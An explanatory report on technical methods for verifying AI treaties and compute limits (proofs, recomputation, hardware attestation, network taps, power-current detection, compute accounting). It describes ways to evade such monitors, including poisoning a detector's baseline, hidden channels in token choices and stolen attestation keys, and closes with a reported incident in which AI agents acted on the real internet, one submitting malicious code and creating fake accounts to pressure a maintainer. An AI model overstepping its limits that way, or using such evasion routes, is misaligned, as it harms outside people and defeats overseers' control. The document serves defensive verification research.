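Failed checks on honest answers are a bigger problem. Suppose the provider serves the 16-bit model and the whole-number version gives a different answer 7 percent of the time. About 210 of the 3,000 checks would then fail without any cheating. Cheating on one answer in a thousand would add about three failures, while chance alone commonly moves the total by 14 or so in either direction. To catch small violations, the parties need either a served model that exactly matches the proved one or a looser test that honest answers almost always pass.

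The provider must also commit to a record of its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, or it could replace the bad ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes a design for checks between parties that distrust each other, therefore draws its random samples from records the provider has already committed to. Sampling still cannot find answers that the provider never recorded.

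Rare violations are much harder to catch. If 10,000 of 17 billion answers came from a forbidden model, the verifier would need about 5.1 million proofs for the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one. One H100 would take about 550 days to produce them. A large company could finish in a day with 550 chips, so even this is feasible if the stakes are high enough. The verifier would have to download about 96 terabytes of proofs, and checking them would take a 24-core machine more than seven weeks.

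If only one of the 17 billion answers broke the rule, the verifier would have to check 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. This would take about 16 billion proofs and 1.7 million GPU-days. Sampling is therefore suited to catching violations that are worthwhile only at scale, such as a provider saving money by sending many customers to a cheaper model. It offers little protection against a developer who asks a forbidden model a few important research questions.

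### How far proofs of training lag behind

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. A proof of training must also cover the backward calculation of how each weight should change, usually for hundreds of thousands of steps.

The most advanced systems avoid much of the work by proving a light form of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step of this training for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VFT needs 17 to 31 seconds per step but uses two to four GPUs. VeriDP proves that each training step followed certain privacy rules, but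 the largest model it has handled has 11 million weights.

At an overhead of 1,000 times, a developer that trained a model for three months would need about 250 years on the same machines to prove the whole run. If proofs of training became as efficient as FlashProve, the developer would still need about 18 to 24 years.

Sampling helps less for training than for inference, because a training run has far fewer steps than a popular chatbot has answers. Suppose a run has a million steps and the verifier asks for proofs of 3,000, enough to catch cheating on one step in a thousand. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, those proofs would take three times as much compute as the whole training run.

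*zkLLMPoT* (2026) leaves the training steps out of the proof. The developer proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, so the work required doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens, proving the operations covered takes an estimated 131 seconds. The researchers got this figure by timing the operations separately on artificial data and adding up the results.

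Even a complete proof of this kind would not show whether a developer stayed within the training limit described earlier, because a developer can reach the same score with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. But they agree that governments currently have no technical means of verifying training and rely on developers to report their own computing use. Anyone negotiating an agreement now should assume that proofs can check samples of inference but not yet the training of a leading model.

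### Running the computation again

Recomputation, which means running a claimed computation again and comparing the results, takes about as much computing power as the original work. Checking 3,000 answers this way takes as much as producing 3,000 answers, whereas proving them with FlashProve takes as much as producing 210,000 to 285,000. Repeating 3,000 steps of the million-step training run adds only 0.3 percent to the computing power it uses. Of the two methods, only recomputation is therefore practical for large training runs today.

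Its main technical difficulty is that two computers can run the same computation correctly and get different results. AI chips round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A data centre constantly changes this order, for example when it processes more users' requests together. Solberg notes that once a single token changes, every token after it changes too.

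One solution is software that always performs the operations in the same order. Early versions slowed language models by about 20 percent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown with its version. Researchers have also reproduced answers bit for bit without replacing the usual software.

Verde settles disputes between several computers that did the same job, and it relies on reproducible arithmetic. In schemes of this type, a referee who receives two different results finds the first step at which the computers disagreed and repeats only that step. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), the overhead is negligible, but at least one of the computers has to be honest. Two rival states could each run one of the computers, so that each would only have to trust its own.

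Other methods allow small differences between runs. DiFR fixes the random numbers used to choose each token and measures how far the reported tokens differ from those a second run would produce. TOPLOC compares fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. Both can work with ordinary software, but a dishonest provider can hide a little forbidden activity within the allowed differences.

The larger drawback of recomputation is that whoever repeats the work needs information the prover wants to hide. This includes the weights and the users' questions, or the training data when checking a training run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on machines with no outside connection, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. Rivals would then have to agree on who builds and guards those machines.

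Several computers can also repeat a computation without showing anyone the data. Each holds a scrambled share of the data, which none can read alone, and they work out the answer together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check of the model's identity to such a system. On a model with 7 billion weights, the resulting system ran about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method as of February 2026, nine months before FlashProve. It resists many known attacks but gives weaker guarantees than a proof.

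## Does hardware attestation remove trust or move it to the chip maker?

Proofs are still slow, and recomputation exposes the prover's secrets to whoever repeats the work. Hardware attestation is meant to avoid both problems. The chip that runs a model signs a statement about the software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. The chip signs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that should keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there.

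### From a key in the chip to an encrypted question

Suppose a customer wants to send a confidential question to a model in someone else's data centre. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of attestation that works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key that nobody should be able to read out, and vouches for the matching public key.
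2. When the protected environment starts, the chip hashes the firmware and software it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The software inside creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the public one together with the measurements.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with published fingerprints of the software the provider promised to run.
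5. If they match, the customer encrypts the question so that only the software inside the protected environment can read it.

Without the new encryption key, a dishonest provider could show the customer a genuine attestation from one machine and send the question to another.

A processor alone is too slow for large models, so the protection has to extend to the GPU. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and can produce their own attestations. The protected software on the processor checks the GPU's attestation before sending it any weights or questions, which stay encrypted in transit. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere began selling this combination in September 2026. Every answer comes with an attestation report, though Kerner could not establish whether the check happens for every request or only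 when the machine starts.

Attestation adds little computation because the chip runs the model once, in the ordinary way. The extra work is mainly encrypting data that leaves the chip and signing a short statement. Schnabl and colleagues measured 1.84 tokens a second inside a protected environment and 2.04 outside it on the same number of processor cores, a slowdown of about 10 percent. The cost per token was 2.2 times as high, mostly because they had to rent a larger machine and leave part of it to the host system. FlashProve, by comparison, needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference.

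Those measurements come from a processor without a GPU. Cohere charges nothing extra for its protected service, which suggests the overhead on GPUs is modest too, but Cohere may be absorbing the cost to win customers.

### Whom the verifier now trusts

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check that an answer follows from the committed weights, whereas an attestation shows only that a recognised chip signed a statement. If the manufacturer vouched for a key that was never inside a chip, whoever held that key could sign attestations for software that never ran. The verifier must therefore trust the manufacturer, the employees who handle its keys, and any government that could order the company to misuse them.

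Hardware attestation also requires trust in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check updates to part of this software, so an attacker could load a malicious update, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

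Even a perfect chip reports only a fingerprint of the software. Somebody has to read the source code, check that it does what the provider says, and build it to confirm that the fingerprint matches. Most customers will rely on others to do this.

The prover relies on the same people and components, because its weights sit unencrypted inside the chip while the model runs. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights can stay on the prover's own machines.

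### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers announced three attacks that require physical access to a machine. One, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, could read secrets from Intel's protected environments, including the keys that sign attestations. Another, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, could also alter what ran there. On AMD systems, attackers could use it to plant a backdoor without arousing suspicion, according to The Hacker News (2025).

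Both attacks worked on machines with an older type of memory. In late October, researchers from the same two universities published TEE.fail, an extension of WireTap that worked on the current type of memory and on the newest Intel and AMD processors. The equipment cost about $1,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes.

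A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leaked secret, because its holder can sign false statements that look genuine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that keys taken from the processor also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. An attacker could run an AI model without protection and still pass the attestation check.

The makers did not dispute the findings, but replied that their products were never designed to withstand physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no countermeasures. Intel (2025) said that its standard memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering, though an optional mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It advised customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the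 platforms they are trusting", which in practice means finding out who controls physical access to the hardware.

### What went wrong in private inference

AI companies use attestation mainly for private inference, in which even the provider's staff should be unable to read a customer's questions. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing the technique. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell it.

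An unusually good test of how well inference providers keep secrets came that same month. Since July, researchers at the security company Dragos had sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake login details that existed nowhere else, and watched for anyone trying to use those details. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that intruders had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

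OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers, then removed three of them. It also stopped listing 125 model endpoints as storing no customer data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs all its private inference in protected environments. The intruders got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment and reached a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

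At NEAR AI the protection was switched on, but an intruder exploited a flaw in the software running inside it, a widely used open-source program for running models called SGLang. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed users' requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The flaw was in the approved software, so an accurate attestation would not have revealed it. Measurements taken when software loads also don't show what an intruder later makes it do.

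An outside company, teemoon, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July and had noted in August that certain SGLang controls required no password. But it missed the two other weaknesses that let the intruder reach those controls and run code.

Venice had a different weakness, which a researcher known as KTibow reported in November. The key for encrypting the model's answer travelled outside the encrypted message, and Venice's server rewrote it. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

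These failures came from switched-off protection, flawed software and a badly designed message format, and none required breaking a chip. A competent review might have found all of them. The code was public, but few outsiders had been paid to check it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025.

### A secret test of a secret model

Private inference protects a customer's questions. Schnabl and colleagues use the same hardware for a problem closer to AI verification. A developer won't reveal its weights, and an auditor won't reveal its test questions because the developer could train on them. With this hardware, neither has to trust the other or the machine's owner.

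The protected environment first attests to its own software. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and releases only an overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. It publishes the statement in a public log.

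When the developer later serves the model, another protected environment compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and does not run if they differ. Users receive a signed statement with each answer that links the answer to the tested model and its score. This would catch a company that had one version tested and served another, if users insist on the signed statements.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It used the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

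| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor, same cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protection itself barely changed the scores. Most of the lost accuracy came from using a compressed model with room for less text. Cost is a bigger problem. The reported figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor, and the prices in the paper's table imply about 48 times for the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

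Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. They suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the vendor it trusts. This makes a score harder to fake but increases the risk of leaking the weights, because breaking any one of the systems is enough to expose them. A Chinese developer might accept an audit on a Chinese chip but refuse to load its weights into an American one.

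### Why a treaty is a harder case

Attestation does well on correctness and binding as long as the chip is sound and its key stays secret. It can show that a particular program ran on a particular model, using a small fraction of the computation a proof needs. It also has an advantage over proofs on relevance, because it works with almost any ordinary program. An auditor can run a long, complicated safety test that would take far too much computation to prove.

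Hardware attestation is weakest on completeness, because an attestation describes one protected environment and doesn't show what the prover's other chips are doing. Baker and colleagues outline a remedy in which every chip would start only with approved software that records all the chip's work. This would require much more robust security features than current AI chips have, and it would still miss chips without those features.

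How far the parties can rely on the other answers, including secrecy, depends on who might attack the machine. A cloud customer mostly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest employees of the provider. The provider guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with the machines, so such a customer may reasonably accept that the chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

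Under a treaty, the suspected party owns the machine. A state that wanted to cheat could open its own servers in private, with expert help and as much time as it needed. It would already have control of the operating system, which the TEE.fail attack also requires. Manufacturers can cancel a key they know is stolen, but the state would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A country checking another's data centres may trust the chip maker no more than the owner. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have to trust them not to help the US government forge attestations about American data centres. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese data centres that used Huawei's chips. Even if both sides trusted the makers, a flaw in the silicon could be impossible to fix without replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million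 Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, the security features of AI chips will probably have flaws that a determined state could exploit, though they accept that existing features might be good enough. Cameras, seals and random inspections could make physical tampering harder to hide. They also suggest moving the checks to separate, simpler devices that both sides can examine, which would avoid redesigning or replacing every AI chip. The parties would still have to trust hardware, but they could choose it for security instead of speed.

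## What ties a proof to the real chips and shows that nothing else was run?

A proof establishes only a fact about numbers, so anyone who holds the weights can produce one on any suitable computer, even weeks after the event. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could become one of several tools for checking limits on AI development. On its own, such a proof doesn't show that the same model answers the public, that a real customer asked the question, or that the provider's other chips were switched off.

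Suppose proofs of training have become practical, and a developer has promised that no training run will exceed 10²⁶ operations. The developer proves that ten runs stayed under the limit but doesn't mention an eleventh, which ran in another building and exceeded it. All ten proofs are valid, and the verifier has no reason to doubt them, but they fail on completeness because they don't cover every run.

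Binding can fail even if there were only ten runs. The developer might train its best model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then do a smaller run for show and submit proofs about the smaller one. To prevent this, the evidence has to connect the record to a particular chip, cable or moment. Someone can find the eleventh run only by knowing about every chip and accounting for its time.

### Snapshots of the weights

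In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should keep a trace of training. Occasionally, a chip would hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read their hashes, and the developer would have to show where in its records each hash came from.

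The chips that did the eleventh run would hold hashes that match none of the ten records. But the scheme relies on the chip's own software to take accurate snapshots, so it has the same weaknesses as attestation. The inspectors also need a complete list of chips to sample from, so Shavit combined the snapshots with monitoring of the chip supply chain.

A snapshot shows which weights a chip held, but the verifier may also want to know how the developer produced them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud describe a way to check this. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and the verifier repeats parts of it to see whether one saved copy of the weights leads to the next.

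The researchers also found a test that needs less computation. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer claims to have used a batch of data that it actually skipped, the copy of the model saved just afterwards won't show the advantage on that batch. The test is weaker against small additions, such as a few hundred examples that plant a hidden behaviour. It also requires the verifier, or somebody the verifier trusts, to handle both the data and the weights. It checks only one model against one dataset, so it cannot reveal whether the developer trained another model.

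### Fingerprinting all the traffic

The remaining tools are meant to avoid relying on the AI chips. A data centre is useful only if it receives questions and sends out results, and nearly all of that traffic passes through a limited number of cables. A network tap on each cable can copy or fingerprint the traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would do this without showing the verifier any of the traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, fits such taps into a larger system. The main steps are as follows.

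1. The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data inside a guarded room on its own site.
4. Computers in that room repeat the claimed work and check that it gives the recorded output.

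If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check. The prover can't make up a question and answer afterwards, because the hashes fix what passed through the cable and when. The taps are meant to stop hidden work from being useful. A computation that left no trace in the traffic would escape the sampling, but its results couldn't leave the building.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The verifier supplies the chip that computes the hashes. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything that chip sends, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

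A dishonest prover could try to hide messages in network traffic, either in the packet header fields that a sender can fill freely or in the gaps between packets. The device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and sends packets on a fixed schedule. If one side alone chose the random numbers, it could use them to carry a message, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

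The hardest place to police is the text of the AI's answers. When a verifier repeats a computation and accepts small numerical differences, a prover can sometimes choose between two acceptable words and so encode a secret. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, it comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

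which is enough to smuggle out a model of one terabyte in under three days. This assumes that every GPU is busy and that the prover controls all the answers. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would close most of this channel. By comparison, pretending that hardware had failed in the middle of an answer would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Even a very narrow channel out of the data centre can carry a useful result. At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leave, but the result of a hidden experiment comparing two training methods fits in one bit. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device cannot prevent this and that other checks must measure how busy the chips are. They also leave incoming traffic unrestricted, so the prover could send secret instructions inside ordinary-looking prompts.

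Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps. Cankaya's working paper sets a cost target of less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent. For inference, one set of taps could surround a few hundred chips. A training run may need a perimeter around the entire cluster, or much faster taps on the internal cables, and engineers don't yet know whether taps that fast are practical. Nobody had demonstrated the complete device in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published their design in June 2026.

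### Questions with a time limit

A chip that trains a secret model has to keep that model in memory. The verifier can check for this by asking the machine for data it should be holding and timing the reply. A server reads its own working memory in roughly 100 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching the same data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late reply suggests that the data was stored elsewhere.

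The verifier can use the same trick to clear a machine's memory. It sends enough random numbers to fill the memory, then asks for some of them back without warning. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that answers everything correctly and on time has no room for anything else. Cankaya's working paper estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in disks would take hours.

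A surprise wipe would be a serious problem for the eleventh training run, which has to keep its half-finished weights from one day to the next. The wipe would destroy any copy on the machine. To save the weights, the developer would have to send them elsewhere, past the taps, which would create traffic it couldn't explain.

The engineering firm Amodo tried the procedure on a tray of Nvidia H200 GPUs and reports in *Memory Wipes* that it is harder in practice than in theory. One reason is that computers hide their memory layout from users, so it is difficult to be sure that the wipe has reached all of the memory. A small part may be impossible to wipe. The timing test also has a gap. According to Cankaya's working paper, there is no known demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

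### Listening to the power supply

Training and inference load a GPU differently, and the difference appears in the current it draws. A verifier can measure this current with a sensor clamped around the supply cable, without touching the chip or its software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested how much a GPU's supply current reveals about its workload, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a single H200 that Amodo hosts. A detector learned only what permitted work looks like, in this case answering prompts and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, for example by alternating it with inference or running both at once.

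The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 GPUs, one on each, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours was inference and the rest was idle time.

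An alarm means only that the GPU did something its owner hadn't declared. The detector cannot tell secret training from a scientific simulation.

Kimpson also tried to sabotage the detector through the recordings of permitted work. The detector learns what is normal from one set of recordings, and a second set is used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. When idle time was missing only from the first set, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes and never raised a false alarm.

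A dishonest owner could get a similar result on purpose. Kimpson added 18 windows (ninety seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The detector then missed all of the best-disguised training. It still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a verifier that tested it with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked. The verifier therefore has to be present when the recordings that set the threshold are made, and be sure that the chip is doing only what its owner says.

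The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading models. The disguises also didn't adapt to the detector. In earlier studies that Kimpson cites, detectors trained on examples of known cheating caught some unfamiliar disguises only about half the time.

Two larger test systems are in progress. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with recomputation, using the DiFR method described earlier. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which makes the project more informative than a company's own demonstration. Amodo's overview reports no results from either project, so there is not yet evidence that these tools work together even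 on a single rack.

### Accounting for all the compute

Taps, wipes and current sensors only cover the machines they are used on. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company can get around almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring effectively. This applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally.

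In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for computing power much as they account for money. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the GPU-hours it used, who ran it and which model or data it involved. It would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, 64 percent of the compute goes to making AI more capable, 19 percent to serving customers and 7 percent sits idle.

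The strength of this method is that the company must account for all of its chips' time. A company with 100,000 identical chips has to account for 33.6 million GPU-hours every fortnight. If its log covers only 30 million, the auditor can ask about the rest. The physical tools make some false entries easier to detect. A current sensor could expose a chip that was training while logged as idle, and an auditor could compare the number of tokens that passed through the taps with the number the chips should have been able to produce.

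Sorting the jobs requires more judgement. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Misclassifying work and using computing power outside the company are among the attacks that worry them most, partly because neither requires an explicit lie.

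Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure. This is their estimate for a proposed system, which is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog a day later, they wrote that they had published it quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

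Even if the estimate is right, 6 percent of a large company's compute is a lot. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 6 percent of them, or 60,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. The hidden chips would then perform

60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and would pass the limit of 10²⁶ in about 48 days. An error of this size is acceptable if the aim is to cut a company's research compute from two thirds of the total to one fifth. It is too large to show that no run exceeded a fixed limit.

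### Guards, seals and satellites

All of these methods depend on facts about the building that no computer inside it can prove. If the prover runs one extra fibre under the floor, the taps will accurately record the traffic on the cables they are attached to but miss whatever the extra fibre carries. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody else has ruled this out.

According to Cankaya's working paper, this would require guards or cameras to watch continuously who enters the data centre, which devices they handle, the wiring of the taps and the outer perimeter. Sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals from the servers. From time to time, inspectors would check a random sample of splitters, seals and sensors to confirm that each was what it should be. They might send some to a laboratory, so the parts should be easy to swap.

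Power cables and radio waves can also carry messages out of a building. The paper recommends filters and jamming, which it thinks could realistically limit such channels to less than a few thousand bits a second but not eliminate them. Under that limit, sending out a stolen or secretly trained model would take decades at least, but the one-bit result of an experiment could still get out.

Physical guarding has a large advantage over guarding the chips' internal design, because a trained person can find a cable that shouldn't be there, while a flaw in a processor may be invisible even under an electron microscope. The working paper therefore treats any digital device as untrustworthy to a party that didn't make it, even after an inspection, and limits the parts both sides must trust to simple things such as glass fibre and walls.

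Inspecting declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones, so states have to rely on satellites and intelligence services to find those. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that even the simplest agreement, under which monitored chips may only run permitted models, needs separate measures against undeclared computing. An agreement that limits the amount of training would let some training continue, but it would be harder to verify.

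How much this matters depends on how large a hidden site has to be. A site with 60,000 H100s would draw about 80 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, and would be hard to hide from satellites for long. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, those sites would be much harder to find.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty pausing training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they are off, because the technical tools aren't ready. Taps and proofs would later allow the data centres to be switched back on for permitted work.

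### Two warheads that match

Nuclear arms control has a clear example of a mathematically sound proof that depends on a physical fact it cannot establish. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle a thousand warheads. Inspectors need to confirm that each object presented is a real warhead, but the state won't let them learn its design.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through both and counting how many reach a grid of detectors on the far side. An ordinary count would produce an image of the warhead's interior, so before the test the host state secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the image.

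Say a detector would register 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and that 300 get through the reference warhead at that spot. The host loads that detector with 700. If the tested object matches the reference, the detector reads about 1,000 after the test, and so does every other detector, whatever the warhead looks like inside. The inspectors see a blank image and learn only that the object matches. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through at the same spot, the detector reads 1,100.

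The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. It must therefore prepare two identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object. A set made for the fake has an even chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, where it would produce a visible image. Ten repetitions would reduce the host's chance of cheating undetected to about one in a thousand.

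R. Scott Kemp and colleagues described another method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), which sends high-energy photons through the warhead and onto a foil containing a secret mixture of materials. Each isotope in the warhead removes photons of particular energies from the beam, which changes how the foil glows. Two identical warheads make the same foil glow in the same way. But the inspectors don't know what is in the foil, so they cannot work out what is in the warhead.

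Both methods hide information mostly through physics instead of electronics. According to Cankaya's working paper, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

But both methods show only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a dummy and the state presents a thousand copies of it, every one will pass. Inspectors could choose a missile on active duty at short notice and take the reference from it, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. They would then have to keep the warhead under seal and in sight all the way to the test site. The cryptography does not help with this step, and it cannot detect warheads in a bunker that the state never declared.

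In Kimpson's comparison with AI, the recordings of permitted work correspond to the reference warhead, and the hard problem is to show that they are genuine. The commitment to a model's weights has the same weakness, since a company can commit to a cautious model and use another. A public chatbot is somewhat like the missile on active duty, because a company has commercial reasons to serve customers the product it actually sells. Inspectors can therefore pose as ordinary customers and demand proofs for the answers they receive. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no such customers, so inspectors would have to go inside the company to find out what is running.

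## What can a human auditor judge that a fixed proof cannot?

An inspector inside a company can ask questions that nobody thought of beforehand. A zero-knowledge proof establishes only one statement, which the parties have to write down as a predicate before the prover can start. Many claims about AI safety have no agreed predicate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is low, and that the company's threat modelling (working out how a model could cause harm) is sufficient. Nobody knows how to write either claim as a set of equations.

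Suppose an agreement requires "adequate" safeguards against misuse. The parties could replace that word with a test, such as refusing 99 percent of 5,000 dangerous requests. A developer could prove that its model passed, but the proof would not show that the model refuses other dangerous requests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, says existing benchmarks have a similar problem, because it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the tests.

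A developer could prove that a training dataset contains none of the texts on a forbidden list, but the proof would not show whether somebody had picked thousands of harmless-looking texts for their combined effect on the model. To judge that, an auditor would want to know where the texts came from and why the developer chose them over others.

Auditors also have to decide whether to believe explanations. Suppose the company described earlier says that its log leaves 3.6 million GPU-hours unaccounted for because a cooling failure shut down one hall for two weeks. An auditor can ask for the repair invoices, talk to the technicians and check how much electricity the hall used. If the hall drew full power throughout, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy even if the treaty's negotiators didn't foresee it.

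### An inquiry that kept changing its question

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) conducted an inquiry of this kind into one of its own tests. It had been measuring how well AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) could break into computer systems. In one exercise, the agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Success is easy to write as a predicate, because the agent either has the data or doesn't.

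On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some agents had been acting on the real internet. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

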